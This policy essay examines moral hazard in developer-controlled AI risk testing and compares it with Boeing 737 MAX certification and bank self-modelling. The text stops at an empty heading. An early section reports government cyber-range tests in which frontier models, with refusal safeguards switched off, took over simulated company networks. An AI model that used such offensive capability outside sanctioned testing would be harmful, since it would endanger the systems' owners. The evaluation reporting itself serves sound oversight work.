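# Third-party testing and self-regulation of AI systems: moral hazard and the limits of delegated compliance

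## Who tests AI systems for risk, and why the tester's incentives matter

Third-party testing of an AI system means that someone other than the company that built it examines how much harm it could do. Under self-regulation, the company or its industry writes, checks and enforces the safety rules, with little or no legal compulsion. Testing of the most capable general-purpose models falls between the two. The companies that build these models, known as frontier developers, run many of the tests themselves and largely decide which outsiders may test, when, and what those outsiders may publish. Governments then rely on the results. Lawyers and economists have long worried that, under such arrangements, companies will tend to get reassuring results because they gain much from them and lose little if they are wrong.

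### What a risk test measures, and what an audit adds

A risk test is meant to show whether a model can do something dangerous, how reliably, and with how much human help. Cyberattacks are a good example because success is easy to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data in a computer system and the model has to exploit a weakness to fetch it. Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intrusion involves dozens of steps, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps.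 It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

That network had weak defences. By December AISI had a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. The models started from an attacker's computer with no login for the company's systems and were told only to take administrative control of the research department's machines. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) gives the median GPT-6.2 Astra run as 15.4 hours and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

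The conditions of such a test matter as much as the score. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse this kind of request. Zorz also lists three of the institute's own caveats: no human defenders were watching the network, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have raised the score. In the April tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A tester who stopped at ten million would have reported a weaker model without saying anything false. Much of the trouble with incentives in AI testing comes from choices like this one, and less often from outright lying.

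An audit covers more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluation" as measuring the properties of a system or an organisation, and "verification" as confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit, as the paper uses the term, does both against a set of standards, with access to the company's private information. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is safe to release because its safeguards block cyberattacks. A risk test can check those safeguards. An auditor would also want to know whether staff inside the company use a version without them, how well the company protects the model's files from theft, and whether anyone pressed the safety team to sign off early. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

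### The kinds of tester

The developer has better access to its model than any other tester, and usually more money. It typically works from a safety framework, its own written statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Under the framework OpenAI first published in December 2023, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI both wrote this threshold and measures its models against it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records that the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury complained of this practice at a 2024 workshop, describing companies that "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

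An industry body can set common rules or check its members. The Frontier Model Forum, which the developers lead, has so far published statements of good practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have each assessed the other's models, which is the closest members have come to inspecting one another.

Private assessors also test AI systems. An assessor is any party outside the developer that tests, audits or verifies. Private assessors' tests can be much like AISI's. For example, the security company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra to find flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. In a developer-pays arrangement, the developer chooses the assessor and pays the fee. Other assessors rely on philanthropy and charge nothing, but they still need access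 from the developer, which can refuse it next time. They are also small. Brundage and colleagues put the non-profit METR at 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research at 15 to 20, and the whole field at a few hundred people.

An insurer could test an AI system, or pay someone else to test it, before agreeing to cover the developer's losses. It would want an accurate estimate of the risk, since it loses money if it guesses too low. For now this is mostly hypothetical, and some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether.

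Finally, a publicly funded institute can do the testing. AISI, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. A public institute doesn't need the developer's money, but it still needs the developer's cooperation. If a developer doesn't release its model's files, only the developer can supply a version with the safeguards off, and in most cases developers take part voluntarily.

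### Why governments delegate

A public institute can break into a simulated company with a borrowed model, but Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why governments do not do all the testing themselves. Most states struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, frontier models change faster than agencies can adapt, and a proper assessment needs long access to private documents and internal processes. They also argue that a state that already writes and enforces the rules should perhaps not control all the measuring. Private testing also saves public money when developers pay the fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend that private organisations do most of the testing, with governments licensing or supervising them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or hope to build a market in them, so they have some stake in this recommendation. But the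 shortage of expertise is real, and AISI is an exception among government bodies.

The result is delegated compliance, in which the state sets a broad safety goal and private parties decide what the goal requires and whether they have met it. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger calls this transfer of discretion "regulation as delegation". He uses "technologies of compliance" for the software and test suites that turn the legal duty into a routine measurement. Proposals of this kind for AI multiplied in 2026. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published that September by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), lists audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models (independent verification organisations, or IVOs), a single testing entity, government approval before release, and outsiders working inside the companies. CDT warns that a badly designed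 scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### Moral hazard and two problems that resemble it

The phrase "moral hazard" comes from nineteenth-century fire insurance. An owner with a fully insured barn has less reason to worry about sparks. According to Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, insurers of the time used the phrase to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation. They claimed they could control it by refusing customers of bad character and writing contracts that did not tempt the good ones. Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economics in the 1960s. Economists dropped the talk of character, replaced temptation with incentive, and extended the concept to every relationship that involves risk. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* defines moral hazard in similarly general terms, as a situation in which someone has little or no economic reason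 to guard against a risk because the consequences will fall on someone else.

In AI testing, moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or to report less candidly, when others bear much of the resulting harm. This applies even if a frontier developer has no insurance policy. If its model helps criminals shut down a hospital network, the patients, the hospital and the state bear any losses the developer does not have to pay or cannot pay. They in effect insure the developer, but they collect no premium and had no chance to assess the risk beforehand.

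Baker, a critic of the concept of moral hazard, argues that the economists' model assumes that money fully makes up for a loss, that the insured person controls whether the loss happens, and that institutions do nothing to restrain the effect. Injured workers fit this model badly, since few people get careless with a saw because their hand is insured. An AI developer fits it better, because the developer controls testing and release, and other people bear the harm. Whether the third assumption holds for developers depends on how far existing institutions already restrain them. That question has to be settled by evidence, and the answer may differ between industries.

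Two other problems are often called moral hazard. One is conflict of interest, where an assessor's next fee or invitation depends on the company it is judging. The other is the selection of lenient assessors. Suppose ten assessors are all honest and have secure state salaries, but differ in judgment. A developer free to choose among them can pick the one who rates its model safest, so the published reports will lean towards safety even though every assessor reported honestly. In the active form of this, called assessor shopping, a developer obtains several assessments and uses only the best. Neither problem requires moral hazard. A developer that would pay for all the harm its model caused might still hire an assessor who tells it what it wants to hear, and believe the assessment. The remedies also differ, since paying assessors a public salary addresses the conflict of interest but doesn't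 change how much of the harm the developer bears.

### When understating a risk pays

A simple inequality puts the developer's position in order. Suppose its tests suggest that a new model is dangerous. It can report this and hold the model back for repairs, or it can understate the risk and release now. Understating pays when

G > sH + pF

G is the gain from releasing now. H is the added expected harm (the extra damage to everyone multiplied by its probability), and s is the share of that harm the company bears. p is the chance that someone catches the understatement, and F is the penalty that follows.

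The numbers in this example are invented. Releasing now instead of in six months is worth $200 million to the company, so G is $200 million. The flaw adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, so H is $1 billion. The company could pay out at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, so its share s is at most 5% and sH is at most $50 million. A regulator would fine it $500 million but has only a 10% chance of finding out, so pF is another $50 million. The company's expected cost is therefore at most $100 million, which is less than its $200 million gain, so it profits from understating the risk. Society as a whole loses from the release, because the expected harm is $1 billion and the gain is only $200 million (leaving aside any benefit to customers beyond what they pay).

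Changing one term at a time shows how far each would have to move. To tip the balance, s would have to rise above 15%, which bankruptcy rules out in this example unless the company carries insurance, or p above 30%, or the fine above $1.5 billion. Penalty and detection multiply each other, so a very large fine does little where the chance of discovery is close to nil. The arrangements that governments, industries and reformers have tried or proposed act on different terms:

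| Arrangement | Term | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Damages claims, compulsory insurance | s | The company pays for more of the harm, or pays a premium for it in advance |
| Liability shield for developers that pass an assessment | s, downwards | The company gives up some secrecy, which should raise p, and gets protection from some damages claims |
| Back-checks, in which a second tester repeats the measurement | p | A false first report is more likely to come to light |
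| Random assignment of assessors, or pay from a common fund | p | The developer cannot choose a lenient assessor, and the assessor has less reason to please |
| Fines, loss of a licence | F | Discovery costs more |
| Inspection by industry peers | p and F | Experts look more closely, and rivals learn of failures |
| Approval before release | G | A company that fails the test cannot collect the gain |

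The liability shield shows why the terms need to be considered together. If a shield halved the company's share of the harm to 2.5% in the example, p would have to rise from 10% to above 35% for honesty to be more profitable.

The inequality treats a company as a single decision-maker, but companies include engineers who would resign over a false report and executives whose bonuses depend on the launch date. It also assumes that the developer knows H. Often the developer does not, and the same financial incentives then affect an earlier decision about how thoroughly to test. A developer that would lose $200 million by finding a danger has a reason to test briefly, on a small budget, and to report truthfully that it found nothing.

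### The thesis and the main reply to it

The thesis at issue is that when the state leaves AI testing to developers, or to assessors whom developers choose, pay or grant access, the testers usually gain more from understating risk than from reporting it accurately, so their reports will tend to understate it.

Defenders of delegation reply that this argument underrates the incentives developers and assessors already have to be honest. A developer caught hiding a danger would lose business customers and government contracts, and people harmed by its model could sue. Because it will need to persuade the same customers and officials again next year, one misleading report could cost it far more than any fine. An assessor's business depends on being trusted. There is evidence for this reply. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, built its business on manufacturers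 who paid for certification because buyers avoided goods without it. In AI, Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found problems in models before release and that the developers fixed them. Developers can also benefit from a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model that can break into hardened networks is an impressive product. OpenAI itself announced in 2026 that its models might be nearing a more dangerous level of cyber capability.

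The strength of this reply depends mostly on p, because customers can punish only what they find out about, and a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is hard to see from outside. Brundage and colleagues point out that where buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same safety claims for less money. A scandal also hurts other companies in the same industry, as when consumers distrusted other producers after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008. That gives companies a reason to police one another, but the guilty company bears only part of the damage to everyone's reputation. Repeated dealing gives an assessor a reason to protect its reputation, but also a reason to please the developer, which decides whether to invite it back. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard also had reputations to protect, yet both companies collapsed after accounting frauds.

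## Regulation as delegation, and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

After Enron collapsed in 2001, the staff of a US Senate committee looked at the roles of its auditor, directors, bankers and lawyers, the credit raters, the analysts who recommended its shares and the securities regulator. They concluded that virtually nobody had noticed the trouble or, having noticed, had acted on it. Conflicts of interest explain some of this. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, looked for the rest of the explanation in how companies organise their work, and argued that well-meaning people who follow sensible routines can miss the dangers that the law asks them to find. If so, changing who pays the tester would solve only part of the problem.

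The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test case for the argument. Two of the planes crashed within five months, Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the government's behalf, and investigators later obtained the company's internal emails.

### Companies that fill in the law

Bamberger studies rules that leave companies to decide how to comply, unlike the many safety laws that require specific equipment or set a result that an inspector can measure. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required investment advisers who vote on their clients' behalf to adopt procedures "reasonably designed" to serve the clients' best interests. It declined to list procedures that would qualify, because advisers differ too much. New Jersey asked its chemical plants to work out for themselves how terrorists might attack them and what to do about it.

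Regulators have good reasons to set a broad goal and leave the details to the company, which knows its own operations best. Risk comes from many causes that combine differently at different companies, and a precise rule covers only the causes its author thought of. A precise rule can also misdirect effort. Bamberger cites a rule at a neonatal clinic that required extra paperwork whenever a baby died within 30 days of birth. Staff concentrated on getting babies past the thirtieth day, and long-term survival did not improve. Measuring results is also hard when the aim is to prevent something rare, since a year without a terrorist attack shows very little about a plant's security.

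The company then has to decide what the goal means in its own case, how large the risk is, and what to do about it. Bamberger compares this to Congress passing a vague statute and leaving an agency to fill in the details. American law requires the agency to be rational, which means weighing the evidence and considering alternatives, and responsive, which means pursuing the public goal that Congress set instead of its own interests or an industry's. Its decisions must also be reviewable, so it publishes its reasons, and courts can strike down a rule that ignores an important part of the problem.

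A company with similar discretion faces no such demands. The regulator monitors it and threatens penalties, which works when an inspector can tell whether the company has complied. Under a broad rule, there may be nothing definite to inspect. The regulator also delegated because it knew less than the company, and it still knows less when it checks the company's work.

Bamberger follows Freeman, who argued in *The Private Role in Public Governance* (2000) that accountability should fit the dangers of each arrangement. Bamberger does not propose making companies hold public consultations or defend every decision in court, which would be slow and expensive and would expose trade secrets. Fitting accountability to the dangers requires knowing how decisions inside companies go wrong.

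### Routines that filter out warnings

Bamberger argues that a company's behaviour comes from many people, each of whom sees a small part of the whole. Regulators tend instead to picture a company as one person making a conscious choice. This person is either an "amoral calculator", who obeys when disobedience would cost more, or a "good apple", who wants to obey and needs clear instructions.

Nobody can attend to everything, so a company divides its work among units, gives each a narrow task and develops routines for the most common situations. Reports to senior managers have to be short. These arrangements work well for familiar, repeated matters that staff can quantify, but very badly for a tentative warning about something unprecedented. An engineer who notices an oddity is likely to assume it is a problem the team has seen before. A supervisor who has to condense ten reports into one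 leaves out the doubtful parts, and the next supervisor up does the same. People also tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favor and to defend a course they have already announced. As a result, the summary that reaches senior managers may omit the danger even if everyone involved was sincere.

People can also hide a risk by adapting their routines to it. Bamberger's example is the Nut Island sewage plant, which polluted Boston Harbor for decades while managers considered its team a model of efficiency. Headquarters wanted the plant running and on budget. When the pumps wore out, the team used more lubricant, which ended up in the harbour. When grit threatened to clog the tanks, the team limited the inflow, which sent untreated sewage into the harbour by another route. Nobody recorded this as an overflow, because the sewage had never entered the plant. When heavy inflows made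 full treatment impossible, the team added chlorine, which kills marine life. Each adjustment solved an immediate problem and gave the team one less reason to ask headquarters for repairs.

A state agency ran Nut Island, so no owner profited from the pollution. That makes it a clear example of people failing to see problems even without a profit motive, but a less certain guide to companies with owners. Even at Nut Island, the budget played a part, as the team found inexpensive ways to cope.

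Outside monitors can pick up the same blind spots. Bamberger cites a study of more than 4,500 stock analysts that compared those whose employers also sold investment-banking services with those at pure brokerage houses. The first group made less optimistic forecasts, even though their conflict of interest should have made them more optimistic. Optimism rose with the number of years an analyst had covered a company. Bamberger takes this as a sign that analysts gradually come to think like the managers they study. Another possible explanation is that analysts who offend management may lose access to it, and they have more to lose the longer they have covered the company.

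### Why penalties alone would not cure it

A company that understates a risk out of moral hazard has weighed the gain against the possible loss, so someone there must at least suspect that a careful test would find a danger. In Bamberger's cases, nobody does this weighing. If the engineers sincerely believe that the added harm is close to zero, multiplying the fine by ten will not change their behavior, because they do not think the fine applies to them. A finance chief who had helped restructure a company after a fraud conviction told Bamberger that "no one ever thinks they work at a company where bad things happen".

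Harsher supervision can make matters worse. Bamberger cites research in which aggressive monitoring weakened people's sense of duty and made them less willing to share what they knew. Detailed guidance can cause a similar problem. Companies ask regulators what will count as compliance, and once a regulator answers in detail, both sides stop thinking about the original risk and focus on meeting the listed requirements.

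Bamberger still wants penalties for deliberate violations. He claims only that unconscious routines account for some failures, and does not estimate what share. The two explanations also overlap. By his own account, the filtering is worst where a legal goal conflicts with the company's core goals, such as growth or low costs. Financial incentives therefore affect which warnings get through a company's routines. A large enough penalty might persuade executives to pay for a better search, even if it has no effect on an engineer who is already confident.

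### Bamberger's remedies

"Attention regulation" would make a particular person stop and think about a particular risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the accounting law that Congress passed after Enron, requires a public company's managers to assess its internal financial controls every year and vouch for them publicly, and requires the outside auditor to report on the same controls. Of the companies that had to admit to defective controls once the rule took effect, 94% had certified the same controls as effective the quarter before. In 2005 more than 1,250 of about 15,000 public companies disclosed serious weaknesses. Bamberger also cites an experiment in which fraudulent disclosures fell by 30% when participants were more closely involved in making them. The Sarbanes-Oxley figures can't show that managers' attention led to the admissions, because the auditors' scrutiny and some well-publicised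 prosecutions came at about the same time. Bamberger also quotes an estimate that the law cost American companies $35 billion.

Bamberger also wants a wider range of outside monitors, who deal with the company often enough to understand it but still think independently. He suggests insurers, which see losses across a whole industry, and non-profit groups. One such group, the Ethics Resource Center, surveyed staff at a large defence contractor that was meeting its formal legal requirements. It found that 56% of employees had seen what they feared was misconduct or another compliance problem, but comparatively few had reported it because they did not expect their supervisors to believe them. An auditor checking the contractor's filings would have missed this. Bamberger also favours making companies change auditors regularly, because familiarity with a client dulls an auditor's judgment even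 when the fee has no effect on it.

Finally, agencies should act as educators, returning to companies with new questions and information and revising their own guidance as they learn. Psychologists have found that people reason more carefully when they must justify themselves to a reviewer whose opinion they cannot predict, and that they otherwise aim for the answer the reviewer will accept. Regulators must therefore weigh the benefits of being unpredictable against companies' right to know in advance what the law forbids. Bamberger thinks Sarbanes-Oxley does poorly at encouraging this kind of learning, because the SEC endorsed a general framework for internal controls that gives little guidance on how to keep questioning them. Bamberger took up a related problem in 2010, when companies were building their risk routines into software.

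### Compliance for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman raised a similar concern about employment law. American civil-rights statutes forbid discrimination but leave employers largely free to decide how to prevent it, and many employers set up complaint offices. In the early 1990s, Edelman and colleagues interviewed the people who ran these offices and found that they tended to recast discrimination complaints as ordinary problems of management or personality. In Bamberger's account, a right to a workplace free of discrimination had in effect become a right to have a complaint processed. This is symbolic compliance, in which courts and customers can see the office while the rest of the workplace can stay as it was. Edelman argued in later work that judges then began to treat such procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so employers' own reading of the statute ended up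 shaping the law.

Krawiec (2003) put more weight on self-interest in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. Across environmental, securities, health-care and several other branches of law, American courts and agencies reduce a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. Courts seldom know enough to tell a working programme from a cosmetic one, so a company can buy the cheaper kind and receive the same reduction in liability. Lawyers and compliance consultants also benefit, because they sell the programmes and advise on what the vague law requires.

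In the terms of the earlier inequality, a cosmetic programme lowers the penalty without reducing the harm. Krawiec's charge is stronger than Bamberger's because it implies that some companies want this result, whereas Bamberger's engineers do not realise what their routines hide.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation have answers to most of these objections, and they call for substantial safeguards. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes safety rules to fit its own operations and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company pays for an internal inspection group that is independent of the managers it inspects. If managers overrule the group, its head must tell the regulator. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. The regulator starts with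 persuasion and, if that fails, moves up through fines to the loss of a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators would grow too friendly with industry, so they wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) described a related approach, management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to analyse its hazards and plan against them but does not dictate the plan. Food processors, for example, have to identify and monitor the points in production where contamination could enter. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach best suited to industries where companies differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the result. It depends on regulators being able to tell a serious plan from a poor one, and on inspection wherever a company's interests differ from the public's.

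Some evidence suggests that it can work. Lori Bennear (2007) compared roughly 31,000 American manufacturing plants during the 1990s, when 14 states adopted laws of this type for toxic chemicals. Plants under the new laws cut their reported releases more than other plants did. The plants reported these figures themselves, so some of the improvement may reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases.

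Defenders of delegation say it needs inspectors whom managers cannot silence, a duty to report problems to the regulator, a regulator skilled enough to question what it is told, and a credible threat of enforcement. American aviation appeared to have most of these.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' engineers make many of the detailed findings. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives check on the agency's behalf whether systems and designs meet FAA requirements. Boeing pays their salaries. Their position is much like that of a safety team inside an AI company, except that they also hold a formal commission from the government.

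The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, and gave the MAX larger engines in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing's engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

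On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had suffered the same fault with a different crew, and a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told them which switches to turn off. That flight's captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

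The fullest account of how the FAA approved this design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, often in the language of a prosecutor, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews to draw on, and much of what follows rests on Boeing's own documents. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, a company could satisfy every rule and still build an aircraft with this flaw.

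### Failures of routine

In safety recommendations issued in September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly, for which FAA guidance allows four seconds. Boeing's engineers had tested the scenario in a simulator, but they triggered MCAS by itself and did not reproduce the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real aircraft, a failed sensor also sets off a shaking control column and conflicting warnings, so the pilots in the simulator had an easier problem than the pilots of the Lion Air flight that crashed into the Java Sea.

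This looks like one of Bamberger's routines, because the test followed an accepted method that left out what mattered. In 2016 the engineers made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, but according to the House committee, Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if it failed. The system had already been assessed, and staff treated the new version as a modification of something familiar.

The emails from that summer fit the theory even better. After a test flight in June 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns about how MCAS would behave on faulty sensor data, and colleagues discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. "I don't think this is safety," a colleague replied, adding that a pilot might fight the software and over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. The colleague had fairly described what would happen in both crashes,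 but had not classed it as a safety issue, so nobody would act on it. Nobody in the exchange mentioned money or deadlines.

Information also failed to travel upwards. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign. He told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how badly one of Boeing's test pilots had coped with it. No engineers reported to him directly, and he said he had relied on engineers' advice. His account may be self-serving, but the FAA, which had no commercial interest in the aircraft, had similar gaps in its knowledge. Its offices did not share what they knew about MCAS, and the officials who agreed to remove it from the pilots' manual did not know that Boeing had just made it stronger.

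### Failures of incentive

In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million with this one customer, and at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option. Boeing made avoiding the requirement a design objective.

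In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to their minutes, emphasising it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, accepted the plan. The employees knew what would interest the regulator and deliberately chose wording that would attract less scrutiny, so their conduct can be explained without an unconscious filter.

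In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much pilot training the MAX required. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

The warning light that should have alerted pilots when their two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional extra. Boeing missed this by mistake when it tested the software in July 2015. In August 2017 it discovered that the light did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, decided to leave the repair until 2020, and did not tell the airlines. An authorised representative consented to the delay. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect by the time of the Lion Air crash, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the light as if it worked.

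Pressure from Boeing may help explain why the representatives were so accommodating. In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure from the company. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the survey came before the crashes, so hindsight cannot have influenced the replies. In a draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff from early 2020, 49% of respondents thought that the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought it delegated too much to industry, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason why colleagues kept quiet. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in several cases after Boeing objected, including on lightning protection for another airliner, the 787.

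### The ten-second test

The most troubling evidence does not fit easily into either group. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers copied the finding into at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

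The moral hazard explanation is that a ten-second reaction was an argument for simulator training, which Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid. Bamberger might reply that people stop reading a line they see in document after document. The records don't show which explanation is right, and both could be true of different people in the same meeting.

The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, which counts against the simplest version of moral hazard, in which the company knew the danger and gambled because others would suffer for it. If only the Southwest discount had been at stake, a deliberate gamble would have made financial sense only if managers put the chance of such a disaster below about 2%. Boeing had more at stake than that, because other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training, so this calculation alone proves nothing. But it makes it likely that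 the people in charge thought the danger was remote and had not tried very hard to find out whether it was.

On balance, incentives best explain what Boeing told the regulator, and routine why its engineers misjudged the hazard. The two problems made each other worse. An FAA specialist who knew that MCAS was new, powerful and dependent on one sensor might have questioned the hazard assessment that Boeing's engineers had stopped questioning. But Boeing kept MCAS inconspicuous for commercial reasons, so few FAA specialists knew enough about it to do so.

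Defenders of delegation can fairly say that they had a different system in mind. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted an internal inspector who must report to the regulator when managers overrule a concern. Boeing's representatives raised concerns that colleagues dismissed, and no rule required anyone to pass those concerns on to the regulator. But aviation had decades of experience with delegation, a specialist regulator and a manufacturer with strong reasons to fear a crash. If aviation still lacked the necessary safeguards, newer schemes will probably lack them too unless the law requires them.

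### The 2020 law, and delegation to Boeing in 2026

Congress wrote several of them into law in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system could fail. This would have covered MCAS regardless of what Boeing called it. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. This requirement resembles Bamberger's attention regulation because it forces an outsider to examine the assumptions everything else depends on.

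Other provisions deal with incentives. The FAA approves each new representative individually and assigns its own advisers to keep in touch with them, and a supervisor who interferes with a representative's work faces a civil penalty. Boeing still pays the representatives. Experts appointed under the Act reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. They found that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' reporting lines in a way that left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking of staff for lay-offs. They also found that senior managers and the rest of the workforce had very different impressions of the company's safety culture.

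The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and renewed the company's authorisation for three years from June 2025. It has been more cautious about the certificates that declare each finished aircraft fit to fly. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and in September 2025 it gave part of the task back, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement is a modest form of back-check, because the FAA can compare its own findings with Boeing's. But it only checks whether an aircraft matches its approved design, which for the 737 MAX included MCAS.

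## Technologies of compliance, and banks that modelled their own risk

Boeing's engineers put their assumption about pilots' reactions into documents that a regulator could ask to read, but many companies now keep such assumptions in software that scores hazards, checks transactions and reports whether the company is complying. In *Technologies of Compliance* (Texas Law Review, 2010), Bamberger argued that a legal duty changes when programmers turn it into code, and that managers and regulators may not notice the change.

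Banking offers unusually good evidence on this. From 2007, regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much shareholders' money they needed to cover possible loan losses. Economists could later compare the banks' predictions with actual defaults.

### How a principle becomes a line of code

Companies have good reasons to automate compliance. *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule* (Packin, 2018) cites an estimate that the six largest American banks spent $70.2 billion on compliance in 2013, about twice as much as in 2007. Software can also look at every transaction, while an inspector has time for only a few.

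But a computer can only apply conditions that somebody has spelled out. Lawyers explain the duty to programmers, who may know little law, and the programmers in effect interpret the law when they turn that explanation into tests a machine can run. Caroline Bradley, who reviewed Bamberger's article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2009, describes a process in which separate groups of experts communicate imperfectly.

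The SEC's rule that advisers voting on their clients' behalf need "reasonably designed" procedures shows how this could happen. The SEC deliberately avoided a fixed rule, but a program can't apply the phrase "reasonably designed" directly, so a programmer has to supply one. Suppose the programmer makes the software flag a conflict of interest whenever the adviser earns more than $100,000 a year from the company holding the vote. An adviser who earns $95,000 would get no warning, nor would one whose brother runs the company, unless the database records family relationships.

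Managers then see a score or a green light without the doubts that went into the estimate, and people tend to defer to a computer's answer, especially when it suits them. Outsiders can't easily question the result either because, as Packin points out, companies often keep the code secret, and it would be hard to understand even if they published it. An agency could not interpret the same law so privately. Bamberger concluded that a system bought to control risk can become a source of it, and he partly blamed such systems for the 2008 financial crisis.

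The software may also change how compliance officers see their job. Dombalagian warns in *Compliance Personnel* that they can come to treat the limits of an automated system as the limits of what they ought to do. He would keep automated surveillance, since it catches routine violations far more thoroughly than occasional investigations do, but he wants compliance officers to have enough standing in the company to overrule the system.

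Bamberger proposes similar remedies. Companies should let regulators see how their systems reach an answer, and regulators should hire people who can understand it. The two sides should keep revising the systems together and leave room for human judgment. These proposals are sensible if the trouble comes from mistranslation and misplaced trust, but they may help less if the company profits from the mistakes. The argument about code doesn't establish how often that happens.

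### A capital requirement that the bank computes itself

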